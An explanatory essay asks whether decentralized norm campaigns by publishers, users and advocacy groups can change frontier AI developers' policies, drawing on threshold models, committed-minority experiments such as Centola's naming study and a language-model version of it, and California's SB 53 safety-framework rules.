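# Can decentralized norm campaigns change how AI developers behave?

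## What a norm campaign is and what it tries to change

A norm campaign is an attempt to change what a group of people, companies or governments treats as acceptable conduct, chiefly through persuasion and social pressure. Such campaigns helped win women the vote and produce a treaty against anti-personnel land mines. In recent years publishers, users and civil society groups have put similar pressure on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, without anyone directing the whole effort. Publishers have closed their archives to the programs that collect training data, users have cancelled subscriptions, as in the ChatGPT boycott, and advocacy groups have written open letters.

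Research on critical mass gives norm campaigners some reason for hope. In one experiment, about a quarter of a group was enough to overturn a habit the rest had settled into. It is harder to say whether something similar could happen among a handful of rival companies, and the answer depends on what a norm is.

### Norms and conventions

People follow a social norm on condition that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) gives the example of unpaid dues, where "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse. Moral norms apply whatever others do, so few would forgive a soldier for killing prisoners because his comrades did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts social norms with tooth brushing, which nearly everyone does in the morning and would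 keep doing if the neighbours stopped.

The state writes a law down, names the people it binds and sets the penalty. People enforce a social norm through gossip, ridicule, ostracism and loss of reputation, and usually nobody can say when it began. That makes norms hard to change on purpose. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that there is no simple way to modify a norm, whereas a legislature can modify a law.

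A convention is a shared choice that could just as well have been different, and people keep to it because they benefit from doing what others do. Driving on the right is the standard example, since driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without ever agreeing on one, because otherwise they would get nowhere.

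The difference matters for AI companies. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, explain that in a coordination problem such as driving, it can be enough for people to expect that others will keep to their side. Where a norm asks people to act against their own interest, that expectation alone invites free riding, so people must also expect disapproval or worse if they defect. Most of what campaigners want from AI companies seems to go against the companies' own interest. A company that declines to train on a publisher's articles or turns away a lucrative military customer gives something up, and it gives up more if its rivals don't do the same. Yet Andrighetto and Vriens acknowledge that researchers have usually applied tipping-point models to conventions, like driving on one side of the road.

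### Tipping points

Many people abruptly stopped shaking hands at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In an office, one employee might stop once two or three colleagues have, and another only once nearly everyone has. A person's threshold is the share of others who must change before that person will. The committed minority are the few who refuse every handshake from the first day, whatever anybody thinks of them. Their refusals push more cautious colleagues past their thresholds. The tipping point is the share of refusers beyond which the change continues without outside urging. Critical mass is the size of the smallest committed group that can bring the office to that point, and a norm cascade is the rapid series of adoptions that follows.

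According to Andrighetto and Vriens, early movers act on their own convictions, while the later majority act mostly because expectations have changed. Many in the later group may still like shaking hands even after they stop doing it.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, found the same pattern in the history of women's suffrage. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight did in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that scholars could show that norms reach tipping points but had no theory of why and could not predict where or when.

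### Campaigns without a centre

In a decentralized norm campaign, many independent actors press for the same change in conduct, and no central body can command them. When people still smoked in restaurants, for example, a few regulars might ask for a smoke-free room while a waiter complained about his chest, a local doctor wrote to the newspaper, and a group of parents started eating elsewhere, even if they had all never met.

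Campaigns are often less unified than they look afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the international drive for women's suffrage as three or four overlapping campaigns with different degrees of coordination. But the rule that armies spare medical staff and the wounded goes back largely to one Swiss banker, Henry Dunant, and the organization he helped found, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

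Most of these cases concern governments, but campaigners can also target a company directly, as environmentalists did with McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers. In *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, Sikkink (2024) judged that the most promising norm campaigns on climate are those against fossil fuel companies and the government policies that support them.

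Nobody can bargain for everyone in a campaign with no centre, so a restaurant owner who satisfies the parents may still face the doctor's demands, and has less reason to give way. The demands can also diverge until it is unclear what would count as meeting them. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that in most cases a new norm has to be built into specific rules and organizations before it spreads, partly because people otherwise disagree about what violates it. Women's suffrage was an exception because it spread rapidly before any international rule included it.

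### The companies and their written rules

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full definitions.

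Very few firms meet that description. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety commitment of 29 September 2026, provides a rough list. Its signatories were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The list is imperfect because Nvidia is best known for making chips and every signatory is American, so Chinese developers are missing. The accord is also close to pure self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself. It creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

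Campaigners try to change a developer's behavioural policy, meaning its written rules on what its models will do, who may use them for what, and how it trains and releases them. These rules appear in several kinds of document, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

Usage rules limit what customers may do with a product, for example by banning its use to make weapons or harass people. Anyone can read them, but the company enforces them, mostly out of public view. Model-behaviour documents describe how the model itself should respond, including what it should refuse, how it should handle political questions, and whose instructions take priority. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Outsiders can check compliance with these documents, because anyone with an account can ask the model a question and compare its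 answer with the text.

Training-data rules determine which books, news articles, web pages and user conversations go into a model, and whether the company's crawler (the program that copies web pages) avoids sites whose owners ask it to. A publisher can spot a crawler in its own server records but cannot inspect the training set. Contract terms are even harder to check because they are often confidential. They set what a particular customer, such as a defence ministry, may do, and they can be looser than the public usage rules. A campaign may therefore change the published rules but not the contract that provoked it.

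A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 has made publishing one a legal duty for large frontier developers. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, when it brings in outside assessors and how it guards unreleased models against theft. The developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered.

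### Why the laboratory results may not carry over

Centola, Becker and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on critical mass, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online, put them into groups of 20 to 30, and paid them for giving a pictured face the same name as a random partner. In the simplest form of the theory they were testing, the minority trying to change a convention has no more social power or resources than anyone else, and its strength comes entirely from its commitment. They did not expect their figure for critical mass to be universal.

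Unlike those volunteers, frontier developers are few, and unequal in money and reputation. A volunteer lost money by failing to match a partner, whereas a company may profit from acting differently from its rivals, by winning customers they turn away.

The deeper problem is probably that a campaign against AI developers involves two populations, the customers and the people who set company policy. In the experiment, the people pushing the new name and the people who had to adopt it belonged to one group and interacted repeatedly. The largest AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers, but a few executives and boards write the policies. Similarly, every diner on the restaurant street could come to detest smoke, and the owners could still allow smoking as long as their tables stayed full. So even if there is a tipping point among customers, reaching it would not by itself produce one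 among companies.

Governments are a somewhat closer comparison to AI developers than strangers naming faces, because they too are unequal. Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have adopted them, but added that some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, and their support for a ban in mid-1997 may have helped to set off the cascade later that year, which went ahead even though the United States refused to join. Which AI developers are critical will depend on the rule. Paying publishers could become normal practice even if one company held out, but a ban on some dangerous use might fail if a single capable company kept selling AI for that use.

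### From joining to a lasting norm

For a campaign to change the conduct of the industry, five things have to happen.

1. People join, in large enough numbers and for long enough that a company notices.
2. The company feels a cost, such as lost revenue, departing staff, missing training data or damage to its reputation.
3. It changes a policy because of that cost. It might instead wait, or answer with a press release.
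4. Its rivals follow, though they may have felt no pressure and may stand to gain by doing nothing.
5. The change survives once attention moves on.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than its individual links suggest. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in six chance. The links are not independent, though, and this could improve the odds, because a company that expects its rivals to follow loses less by going first.

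A campaign's success can also mean winning a concession, a policy shift or a norm, and much of the disagreement about whether a campaign worked comes from confusing the three. A concession is a change that one company makes under pressure, whether or not it lasts or anyone copies it, as when a restaurant owner removes the ashtrays on the evening a doctor comes to dinner. A policy shift is a written rule that outsiders can check, like a no-smoking notice on the door. A norm exists only when competitors have adopted the rule too and all the companies follow it without pressure.

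"Without pressure" here means without pressure from campaigners or the law. It doesn't rule out all sanctions, because on Bicchieri's account a social norm may not exist without sanctions of some kind, even if only guilt. If companies keep watching and shaming one another, that is a sign that the norm is working. Another sign, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, is that people who break a norm feel obliged to explain themselves. The United States kept justifying its land mines in South Korea, and they took this as evidence that it recognized the new norm even while declining to obey it. A similar excuse from an AI company would be evidence that a norm was forming, but it would not meet the stricter standard, which requires rivals to actually comply.

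Safety frameworks show how hard that standard can be to apply. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all were reporting consistently. The practice was widespread and perhaps the beginning of a norm. Large developers now face fines for failing to publish a framework or for breaking their own, so their compliance no longer shows whether they would have kept up the practice without the law.

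## How individual thresholds add up to a tipping point

A norm campaign first needs enough people to join, and the number of sympathisers is a poor predictor of whether they will. Two groups with almost identical opinions can behave in opposite ways, depending on how many others each person waits for before joining. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gave the standard explanation, with a riot as its main example. He meant it to apply equally to strikes, voting, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

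His model covers any choice between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. Joining a riot gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. A few people, the instigators, have a threshold of zero and will start alone, while a respectable citizen might wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined. People with the same threshold can have different motives. One may join at 20% because he cares about the cause, and another because he has nothing to lose.

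### Granovetter's crowd

Let x(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined at one step, then at the next step everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be in. So

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

Starting from x(0) = 0, one applies the rule again and again until the number stops changing, which happens where F(x) = x.

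Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by only one point in one person's threshold.

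The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varied its spread. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people out of 100 ended up rioting, but just above 12.2, nearly everyone did. The average threshold was the same in both crowds, but the more varied crowd had more people with low thresholds, whose rioting drew in others.

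The bell curve also shows what a tipping point is in this model. Suppose the average is still 25 and the standard deviation is 10. Left alone, the crowd settles at about one rioter. If some provocation brought out 15 people at once, the count at successive steps would be roughly 15, 16, 18, 24, 48 and 99. If it brought out only 14, and people were free to go home again, the riot would dwindle back to about one. The tipping point is therefore a little over 14%. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* that some of the points where F(x) = x are stable, so that the crowd returns to them after a small disturbance, and others are unstable. The tipping point in this example is one of the unstable points.

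Many norms have changed as in that sequence, slowly at first and then suddenly. Ye and Zino (2024) note in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* that a norm usually lasts far longer than it takes to be replaced, so the share of people who have adopted the new norm follows an S-shaped curve. China's Manchu government began trying to abolish footbinding in 1665, but the practice was still nearly universal in northern rural counties at the start of the twentieth century. Starting in the 1910s, families abandoned it within about thirty years.

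Granovetter thought the one-person difference between the two crowds mattered outside his contrived example. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, 37% of them will contain no instigator, and another 14% will have exactly one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half the crowds will produce one rioter or none, whereas everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

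*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) found that much of this fragility comes from assuming that people apply their thresholds exactly. When people followed their thresholds strictly in crowds at Granovetter's critical spread, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone. When people sometimes joined too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%, all of them did, because occasionally someone joined early and carried the cascade past a gap in the thresholds. Groups of 1,000 reached everyone within ten steps, but groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, since they have larger gaps and fewer people who might join early. An industry with a handful of leading firms may be hard to forecast for the same reason.

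### Where a threshold comes from

Granovetter took thresholds as given, whereas Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, derived them from what a person stands to gain and lose. In their game, people meet in random pairs and each chooses blue or green. Everyone starts with blue, but over time each person comes to prefer green and earns b more from it than from blue. Two people who choose different colours both pay a penalty of up to p, which is larger for whoever made the rarer choice.

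Their formula follows if the penalty for a mismatch is proportional to the share of people choosing the other colour. Let q be the share choosing green. Someone who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then loses p(1 − q), so her expected penalty is p(1 − q)². Someone who picks blue has an expected penalty of pq². The extra expected penalty for picking green is the difference, p(1 − 2q), which falls from p when no one picks green to zero when half do.

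If she thought only about the current round, she would switch once b was at least p(1 − 2q). But she may also believe that her switching will bring the general change forward. Andreoni and colleagues write γ for the number of rounds she thinks she will save, each worth another b to her. She therefore switches when (1 + γ)b ≥ p(1 − 2q), and solving for q gives her threshold:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p.

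The tipping point is the threshold of someone who expects to have no influence (γ = 0), which is 0.5 − 0.5b/p. Once that share has switched, even people who expect no influence do better by switching too.

Suppose the benefit of the new colour is 40% of the maximum penalty (b/p = 0.4). The tipping point is then 30%. A person who expects to speed up the change by one round has a threshold of 10%, and a person with γ = 1.5 has a threshold of zero and will move first. Doubling the benefit would have the same effect on everyone's threshold as halving the penalty.

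Andreoni and colleagues asked which tipping points a group could reach without help. They assumed that γ follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In their simulations, groups with a tipping point below 35% almost always changed, and above 35% the chance of change soon fell to zero. This sharp cut-off follows from the formula. With a tipping point of 30%, about 31% of people have γ of at least 1.5 and will move unprompted, which is enough to reach the tipping point. At 35%, only about 9% will move unprompted, and they have to draw in others step by step. At 43%, a first mover would need to believe she could save more than six rounds, and practically nobody does. The 35% cut-off depends on the assumed spread of beliefs, but other plausible spreads moved it only between about 30% and 40%. The model also predicted well what groups of students did in the laboratory.

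For a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, b is zero and the tipping point is half. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, describes driving as an "arguably too compelling" metaphor for social change. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, and drivers have kept to the right ever since, but Swedish drivers had no stake in staying on the left.

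Andreoni and colleagues studied changes that people would benefit from, but the same arithmetic works when b is negative, as it might be for a company that loses revenue under a new rule whatever its rivals do. If b/p is −0.4, the tipping point rises to 70%. If the loss is larger than the maximum penalty, the tipping point is above 100%, and the rest won't switch however many others do. Harsher disapproval of nonconformists favors the old norm until half the group has changed, and the new norm after that. If the loss stays the same, doubling p would lower the tipping point from 70% to 60%.

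There may also be no tipping point where people define themselves against each other. In Efferson's example, some people refuse to wear face masks in a pandemic because another group wears them, so every new wearer strengthens the refusal. Granovetter's recurrence cannot represent this, because in it an additional joiner never discourages anyone.

### What a committed minority adds

So far the instigators have been ordinary members of the group with low thresholds. Wiedermann and colleagues adapted Granovetter's model to include a committed minority, along with people who will never join. If the committed are a share c of the group and everyone else can be persuaded, the recurrence becomes

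x(t+1) = c + (1 − c)F(x(t)).

In the crowd with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the tipping point was a little over 14%. Three committed people would draw in two or three others and stall. Four would be enough, because they would bring out a few easily persuaded people, who would bring out a few more, and since the four never leave, the count would slowly pass 14 and then rise quickly. So the critical mass is about 4% although the tipping point is about 14%, and the two figures are easy to confuse when campaigners quote them. If 20 of the 100 would never join under any circumstances, the committed group would have to number about five, and the riot would level off at 80.

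Most of the published figures for committed minorities come from models of pure conventions, in which people try to agree on a word. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known of these models, the naming game. Each person keeps a list of names for an object. A speaker picks a name at random from her list and says it to a listener. If the listener doesn't know the name, he adds it to his list. If he does, the two have agreed, and both delete every other name. Committed people use only the new name and never change their lists.

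Xie and colleagues found that in this game a committed minority of about 10% is enough to convert everyone. Someone who has only ever used the old name hears the new one from a committed speaker and now knows both. Which one he keeps depends on his next few conversations. When committed speakers are rare, he will probably meet users of the old name first and forget the new one. Above about 10%, enough people know both names, and there are enough committed speakers to finish converting them, that the new name gains users faster than it loses them.

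The model behind the 2018 naming experiment by Centola and colleagues gives a higher figure, about 24%, because people in it are harder to shift. Wyse and Foxall (2024) describe the model in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*. Committed people ignore what they hear. Everyone else remembers the last M names they heard and, when it is their turn to speak, uses the one that appears most often, choosing at random if there is a tie.

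Let h be the share of speech that uses the new name. Some of it comes from the committed, who always use it, and the rest from people who happen to have heard it more often than the old one. When the population has settled down,

h = c + (1 − c)Φ(h),

where Φ(h) is the chance that most of a person's last M names were the new one. Apart from the symbols, this is the riot equation with committed rioters, at the point where the numbers have stopped changing.

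With a memory of three names, Φ(h) is 3h² − 2h³, and the equation can be solved by hand. If 10% of the population is committed, h = 1/6 is a solution, and the new name spreads only until it makes up a sixth of all speech. If more than one-ninth of the population (about 11%) is committed, the only solution is h = 1, and everyone ends up using the new name.

### Why the figure moves

The critical mass depends heavily on how many names people remember. With a memory of one or two names, even a tiny committed minority eventually wins, because chance sways everybody else from one conversation to the next while the committed keep pushing in one direction. Solving the equation for longer memories gives a critical mass of about 17% for five names and about 24% for eleven or twelve, which is where the figure for the 2018 experiment comes from. As memory grows without limit, the critical mass approaches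 one half.

This is because people with short memories are more easily misled about how common a name is. If a quarter of speech uses the new name, someone who remembers three names has a 16% chance of having heard it in most of them, while someone who remembers eleven has a 3% chance. People with long memories can judge how common the new name is more accurately, so they are unlikely to adopt it until it is in the majority. This suggests that a campaign can more easily change a practice that people judge by their latest few encounters than one they have years of experience with.

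The size of conversation groups matters too, as does how readily they settle on an agreement. Iacopini and colleagues changed the naming game to let people talk in groups, and groups that could agree did so only some of the time. They simulated it on real patterns of contact, including face-to-face meetings recorded by wearable sensors among 327 people at a French high school. When groups agreed about a third of the times they could, a single committed person converted the whole school in 95% of runs. When groups agreed every time they could, that person had no success.

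Stubborn people are probably easier to convert because people who are slow to settle on one name are also slow to forget the other. A student who remembers both names keeps repeating the new one, while a student who settles at once will usually settle on the old one. However, in runs with a 3% committed minority, when groups were even more reluctant to settle, the new name spread widely but the old one survived beside it. Very small and very large groups helped the minority more than medium-sized ones.

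In other versions of the naming game, which Iacopini and colleagues review, the critical mass ranges from 10% to 40% depending on how committed the minority is, and in some it can shrink almost to zero. The 10% and 24% figures depend on different assumptions about how people remember, talk and agree, so they shouldn't be treated as rival measurements of one quantity.

Networks matter because people usually look at those around them, not at the whole population. Granovetter gave the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. If they are all strangers to him, he stays out. But suppose 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and he counts each friend twice. He then sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. When Granovetter's team simulated many such friendship patterns, the full riot of 100 was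 very fragile and most often shrank to a single rioter. The failed riot was more stable and rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

Wiedermann and colleagues found that a network can make people appear to have different thresholds even when they all follow the same rule. If each person acts when half of her contacts do, someone whose friends are early adopters will act when very few people in the wider population have, while someone in a cautious circle will wait until most have. A campaign may therefore do better by concentrating its supporters in one profession or workplace, where each person sees several others acting, than by scattering the same number across the public.

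### Hidden preferences

A forecaster who knew everyone's threshold could work out in advance whether a norm would tip. But nobody can see thresholds, and people often have good reason to hide the opinions behind them. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting what one privately dislikes because being honest would have bad consequences. On his account, a person acts in public just like a sincere supporter until enough others have spoken out that she can bear the consequences of doing the same.

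This makes forecasting much harder. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person riots and 99 stand by. If a bystander with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly angrier and her threshold falls to 1, all 100 will riot. Nothing in her behaviour reveals the change until the riot has begun. Private opinion can drift like this for years while public conduct stays the same. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) proposes a model of how norms change under those conditions.

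Kuran applied the idea to revolutions, including Iran's in 1979 and those in Eastern Europe in 1989. In the title of a 1991 article, he asked whether it was surprising "that we were surprised". He also pointed out that falsification continues after a revolution, but in the other direction. People who had been content with the old order claim to have always hated it, which makes the revolution look inevitable.

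Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review an early model by the economist George Akerlof that shows how an unpopular norm can survive. People who break the norm gain something material but lose reputation in proportion to the number of people who believe in it. Suppose breaking it is worth 3, and the loss of reputation would be 10 if everyone believed. Someone who privately rejects the norm will still obey it as long as more than 30% of people believe in it. Nearly everyone could therefore obey the norm even when up to 70% of the population privately rejected it.

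The norm can last even longer if people misjudge one another. Each person may think they are the only one with doubts and that the others obey out of conviction, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It differs from preference falsification, which is hiding one's own view, but the two reinforce each other. When people hide their doubts, others feel alone in theirs and are more likely to hide them too. Public signals can break this cycle. In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, a red equals sign in support of it replaced more than 15 million profile pictures on social media, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. People who saw a friend's new picture learned that support was more common, and safer to express, than they might have thought.

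Anonymous polls can also reveal hidden opinions, but they don't measure how many others people would need to see acting before they acted themselves. A sudden upheaval doesn't prove that hidden discontent was widespread. Macy and Evtushenko showed that a few people acting out of character can start a cascade in a large group, even if it has too few instigators and its members have only a weak interest in acting. They suggest that this could explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

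Observers therefore cannot tell from turnout alone whether a campaign of only a few hundred people against an AI developer is one recruit short of a cascade or already includes everyone who will ever join.

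## What experiments found about the size of the minority needed

Researchers cannot observe thresholds in an ordinary crowd, so they have built small societies in the laboratory, set the incentives and counted who switched. These experiments have repeatedly produced tipping points. But a minority large enough to overturn one norm has failed completely against another, so the details of each experiment matter more than the percentage it reports.

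### Renaming a face

Centola and colleagues ran their naming experiment online between July and October 2015, with 194 volunteers in ten groups. Each group saw the same picture of a face throughout. In every round, both players in a random pair typed a name for the face. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw the name their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They never learned how popular a name was in the whole group.

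Each group soon agreed on a name. Then several people secretly working for the experimenters all started typing a different name, such as Mary, and continued until the end. The players could not tell them apart from anyone else.

The ten groups formed five pairs. The two groups in a pair were the same size, but confederates made up less than 25% of one and at least 25% of the other. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round, and people who tried it tended to go back to the old one. With 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it, and with 31% everyone did. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair, the group that failed had one fewer confederate than the group that succeeded.

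Before the experiment, the team had predicted a tipping point near 25% from earlier data on how many past rounds players seem to remember, so the result is more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. But ten groups is a very small sample. If minorities of 25% or more really won only 55% of the time, all five would still win in about one experiment in twenty. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%. A group of 20 cannot have one, because four confederates are 20% and five are 25%. When the researchers simulated groups as small and games as short as their own, the tipping point could lie anywhere between 20% and 30%.

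No player could earn more by switching first. In a group of 24 with six confederates, a player who kept the old name would match 17 of her 23 possible partners and earn about 5 cents a round on average, while the first player to switch would lose about 5 cents a round. A player who knew how many others still used the old name would have kept it, but the players saw one partner at a time, and after a run of confederates some of them evidently concluded that the name had changed. An AI company can read all its rivals' published policies, so it is less likely to make that mistake.

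Centola and colleagues warned that the 25% figure is not universal. They had picked the new names from those that often won in earlier games, so players had little reason to prefer the old one, whereas people outside the laboratory are often attached to their habits. In further simulations, a minority of less than 10% was enough if players valued the new name twice as much as the old one. If they valued the old name twice as much, a committed minority could still win, but it had to be somewhat larger.

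### The same game among language models

Baronchelli, who worked on the 2018 experiment, later helped run a version with language models instead of human players. That study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), used populations of 24 or 48 copies of a large language model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter. Each copy's instructions awarded 100 points for a match, deducted 50 for a mismatch, and included a record of the copy's last few rounds. Once a whole population was using one letter, the researchers added committed copies that always picked the other.

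The share of committed copies needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest share was one copy in 48, for Llama 3, and the highest was 16 in 24, a majority, for the older Llama 2. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the letters without any committed copies.

With the letters Q and M, a minority promoting Q against an established M had to be larger than one promoting M against an established Q, because populations favoured M. A copy with no history picked either letter about equally often, yet populations starting from scratch settled on M far more often than on Q. In tests of Llama 3.1, a copy that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99% of the time, and one that had just failed to match switched 97% of the time. By the third round, copies with a mixed record of matches and failures leaned slightly towards M, and this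 preference grew as more pairs matched on M.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Ashery and colleagues do not treat them as stand-ins for people. They caution that the results depend on the prompt and other settings. But their experiment shows that two conventions can look equally good to any one individual and still differ greatly in how easily a group gives them up, an effect that Centola's team deliberately kept out of its own experiment.

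Time also matters. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, put typical estimates of the critical mass at 20% to 30%. They then simulated people who copy the majority of their neighbours, with committed members who move around the network. In many of their simulations the committed minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took and found that minorities that moved more won much sooner. In the model behind Centola's 2018 experiment, by contrast, a minority that is too small makes almost no progress for a very long time. That experiment lasted 45 rounds on average, which is too short to distinguish a minority that is bound to fail from one that needs more time.

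### When everyone would be better off changing

Neither name for the face was better, whereas campaigners nearly always think their alternative is an improvement. Andreoni and colleagues tested whether a group will change once every member would benefit from changing. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and divided them into 54 societies. Most societies had 20 members and played the blue and green game, in which a mismatch costs money and everyone gradually comes to prefer green.

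The experimenters planted no activists, so the first movers in each society had to come from among its ordinary players. The percentages in this experiment are therefore "tipping thresholds" calculated from the threshold formula, not measurements of an activist group's size. The experimenters varied the threshold in some societies by changing the payoffs, and in others they kept it at 43% and tried to change what players expected of one another. They ran six societies under each of nine conditions.

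| What the experimenters did | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (baseline) | 43% | 0 |
| Raised the benefit of choosing green | 30% | 6 |
| Lowered the penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Let players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Polled players on which colour they preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Described how preferences had shifted in other societies | 43% | 4 |
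| Halved the society to ten people | 43% | 3 |
| Offered prizes to the longest-standing users of the winning colour | 43% | 3 |
| Gave instant feedback on everyone's choices | 43% | 1 |

In the baseline societies, every player eventually preferred green and knew that the others were coming to prefer it too, yet all six societies stayed with blue. Across the first four conditions in the table, the threshold model correctly predicted 23 of 24 outcomes. The exception was a society that kept blue at a threshold of 23%. Some of that accuracy comes from fitting the model to the same data, but when the researchers fitted it to half of the conditions, it still predicted the others well.

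When players could set the penalty for a mismatch themselves, they set it high enough to keep the group from switching to green, even though they would all have gained from the switch. They also raised it as the game went on, which made it more expensive for anyone to go first. Andreoni and colleagues think the players were trying to avoid the losses that come with a period of change. Some of the increases also look like retaliation, because players who had just lost a lot through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty.

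The poll's success is the most encouraging result for campaigners. The experimenters held it in round 14, when most players probably wanted green. The players already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they learned little from the poll that they couldn't have worked out. The poll probably worked because everybody saw the result at the same time and could expect others to act on it.

Instant feedback did much less. One society changed quickly, but in the others players made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline. They could see at once that almost everyone was still choosing blue, which seems to have discouraged them. A campaign that shows a live count of its supporters runs a similar risk while the count is low.

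Prizes for leading the change produced some early movers in all six societies, but only three tipped. The prizes encouraged the boldest players but did not motivate the slightly more cautious ones, who had to switch next for the change to spread. Early movers in general were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform than other players. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies that changed.

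With six societies per condition, the difference between three and five successes could easily be luck, but the difference between none and six is unlikely to be. The players were students, about 20 years old on average, playing for around $36 in a session of little more than an hour. Unlike AI developers, they had no customers, competitors or reputation outside the room to consider.

### Who the first converts are

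Campaigns tend to recruit people who already half agree with them. *Social tipping our way* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024), a set of conference slides, describes experiments in which recruiting such people was the worst choice. The researchers gave each of 12 players a different payoff for the group's expected habit, so that the players' thresholds for switching ran from 26% to 92%. After 15 rounds, when nearly every group had settled on that habit, the researchers paid some players to choose the alternative whatever anyone else did.

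The four paid players made up a third of the group of 12, more than 25%. When the four were the most willing players, the alternative hardly spread. About 26% of the unpaid players chose it in the last round, compared with 23% before the payments began. When the four were the most resistant players, about 80% of the others chose it.

The thresholds explain why. The four most willing players had thresholds of 26%, 39%, 46% and 52%. Once they had switched, a third of the group was using the alternative, but the next player had a threshold of 58%, so the change stopped there. If the four most resistant players switched instead, the player with the 26% threshold joined at once. That made five of 12, or 42%, which was enough for the player at 39%, and the rest of the group followed in the same way.

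The payment in this experiment was large enough to move almost anyone, including people who strongly preferred the old habit, whereas persuasion is rarely that strong. When the researchers offered a smaller payment, targeting the resistant players still produced more change among unpaid players, but the advantage shrank. Unpaid players earned less in the groups that tipped than in those that stayed divided, because most of them had preferred the old habit.

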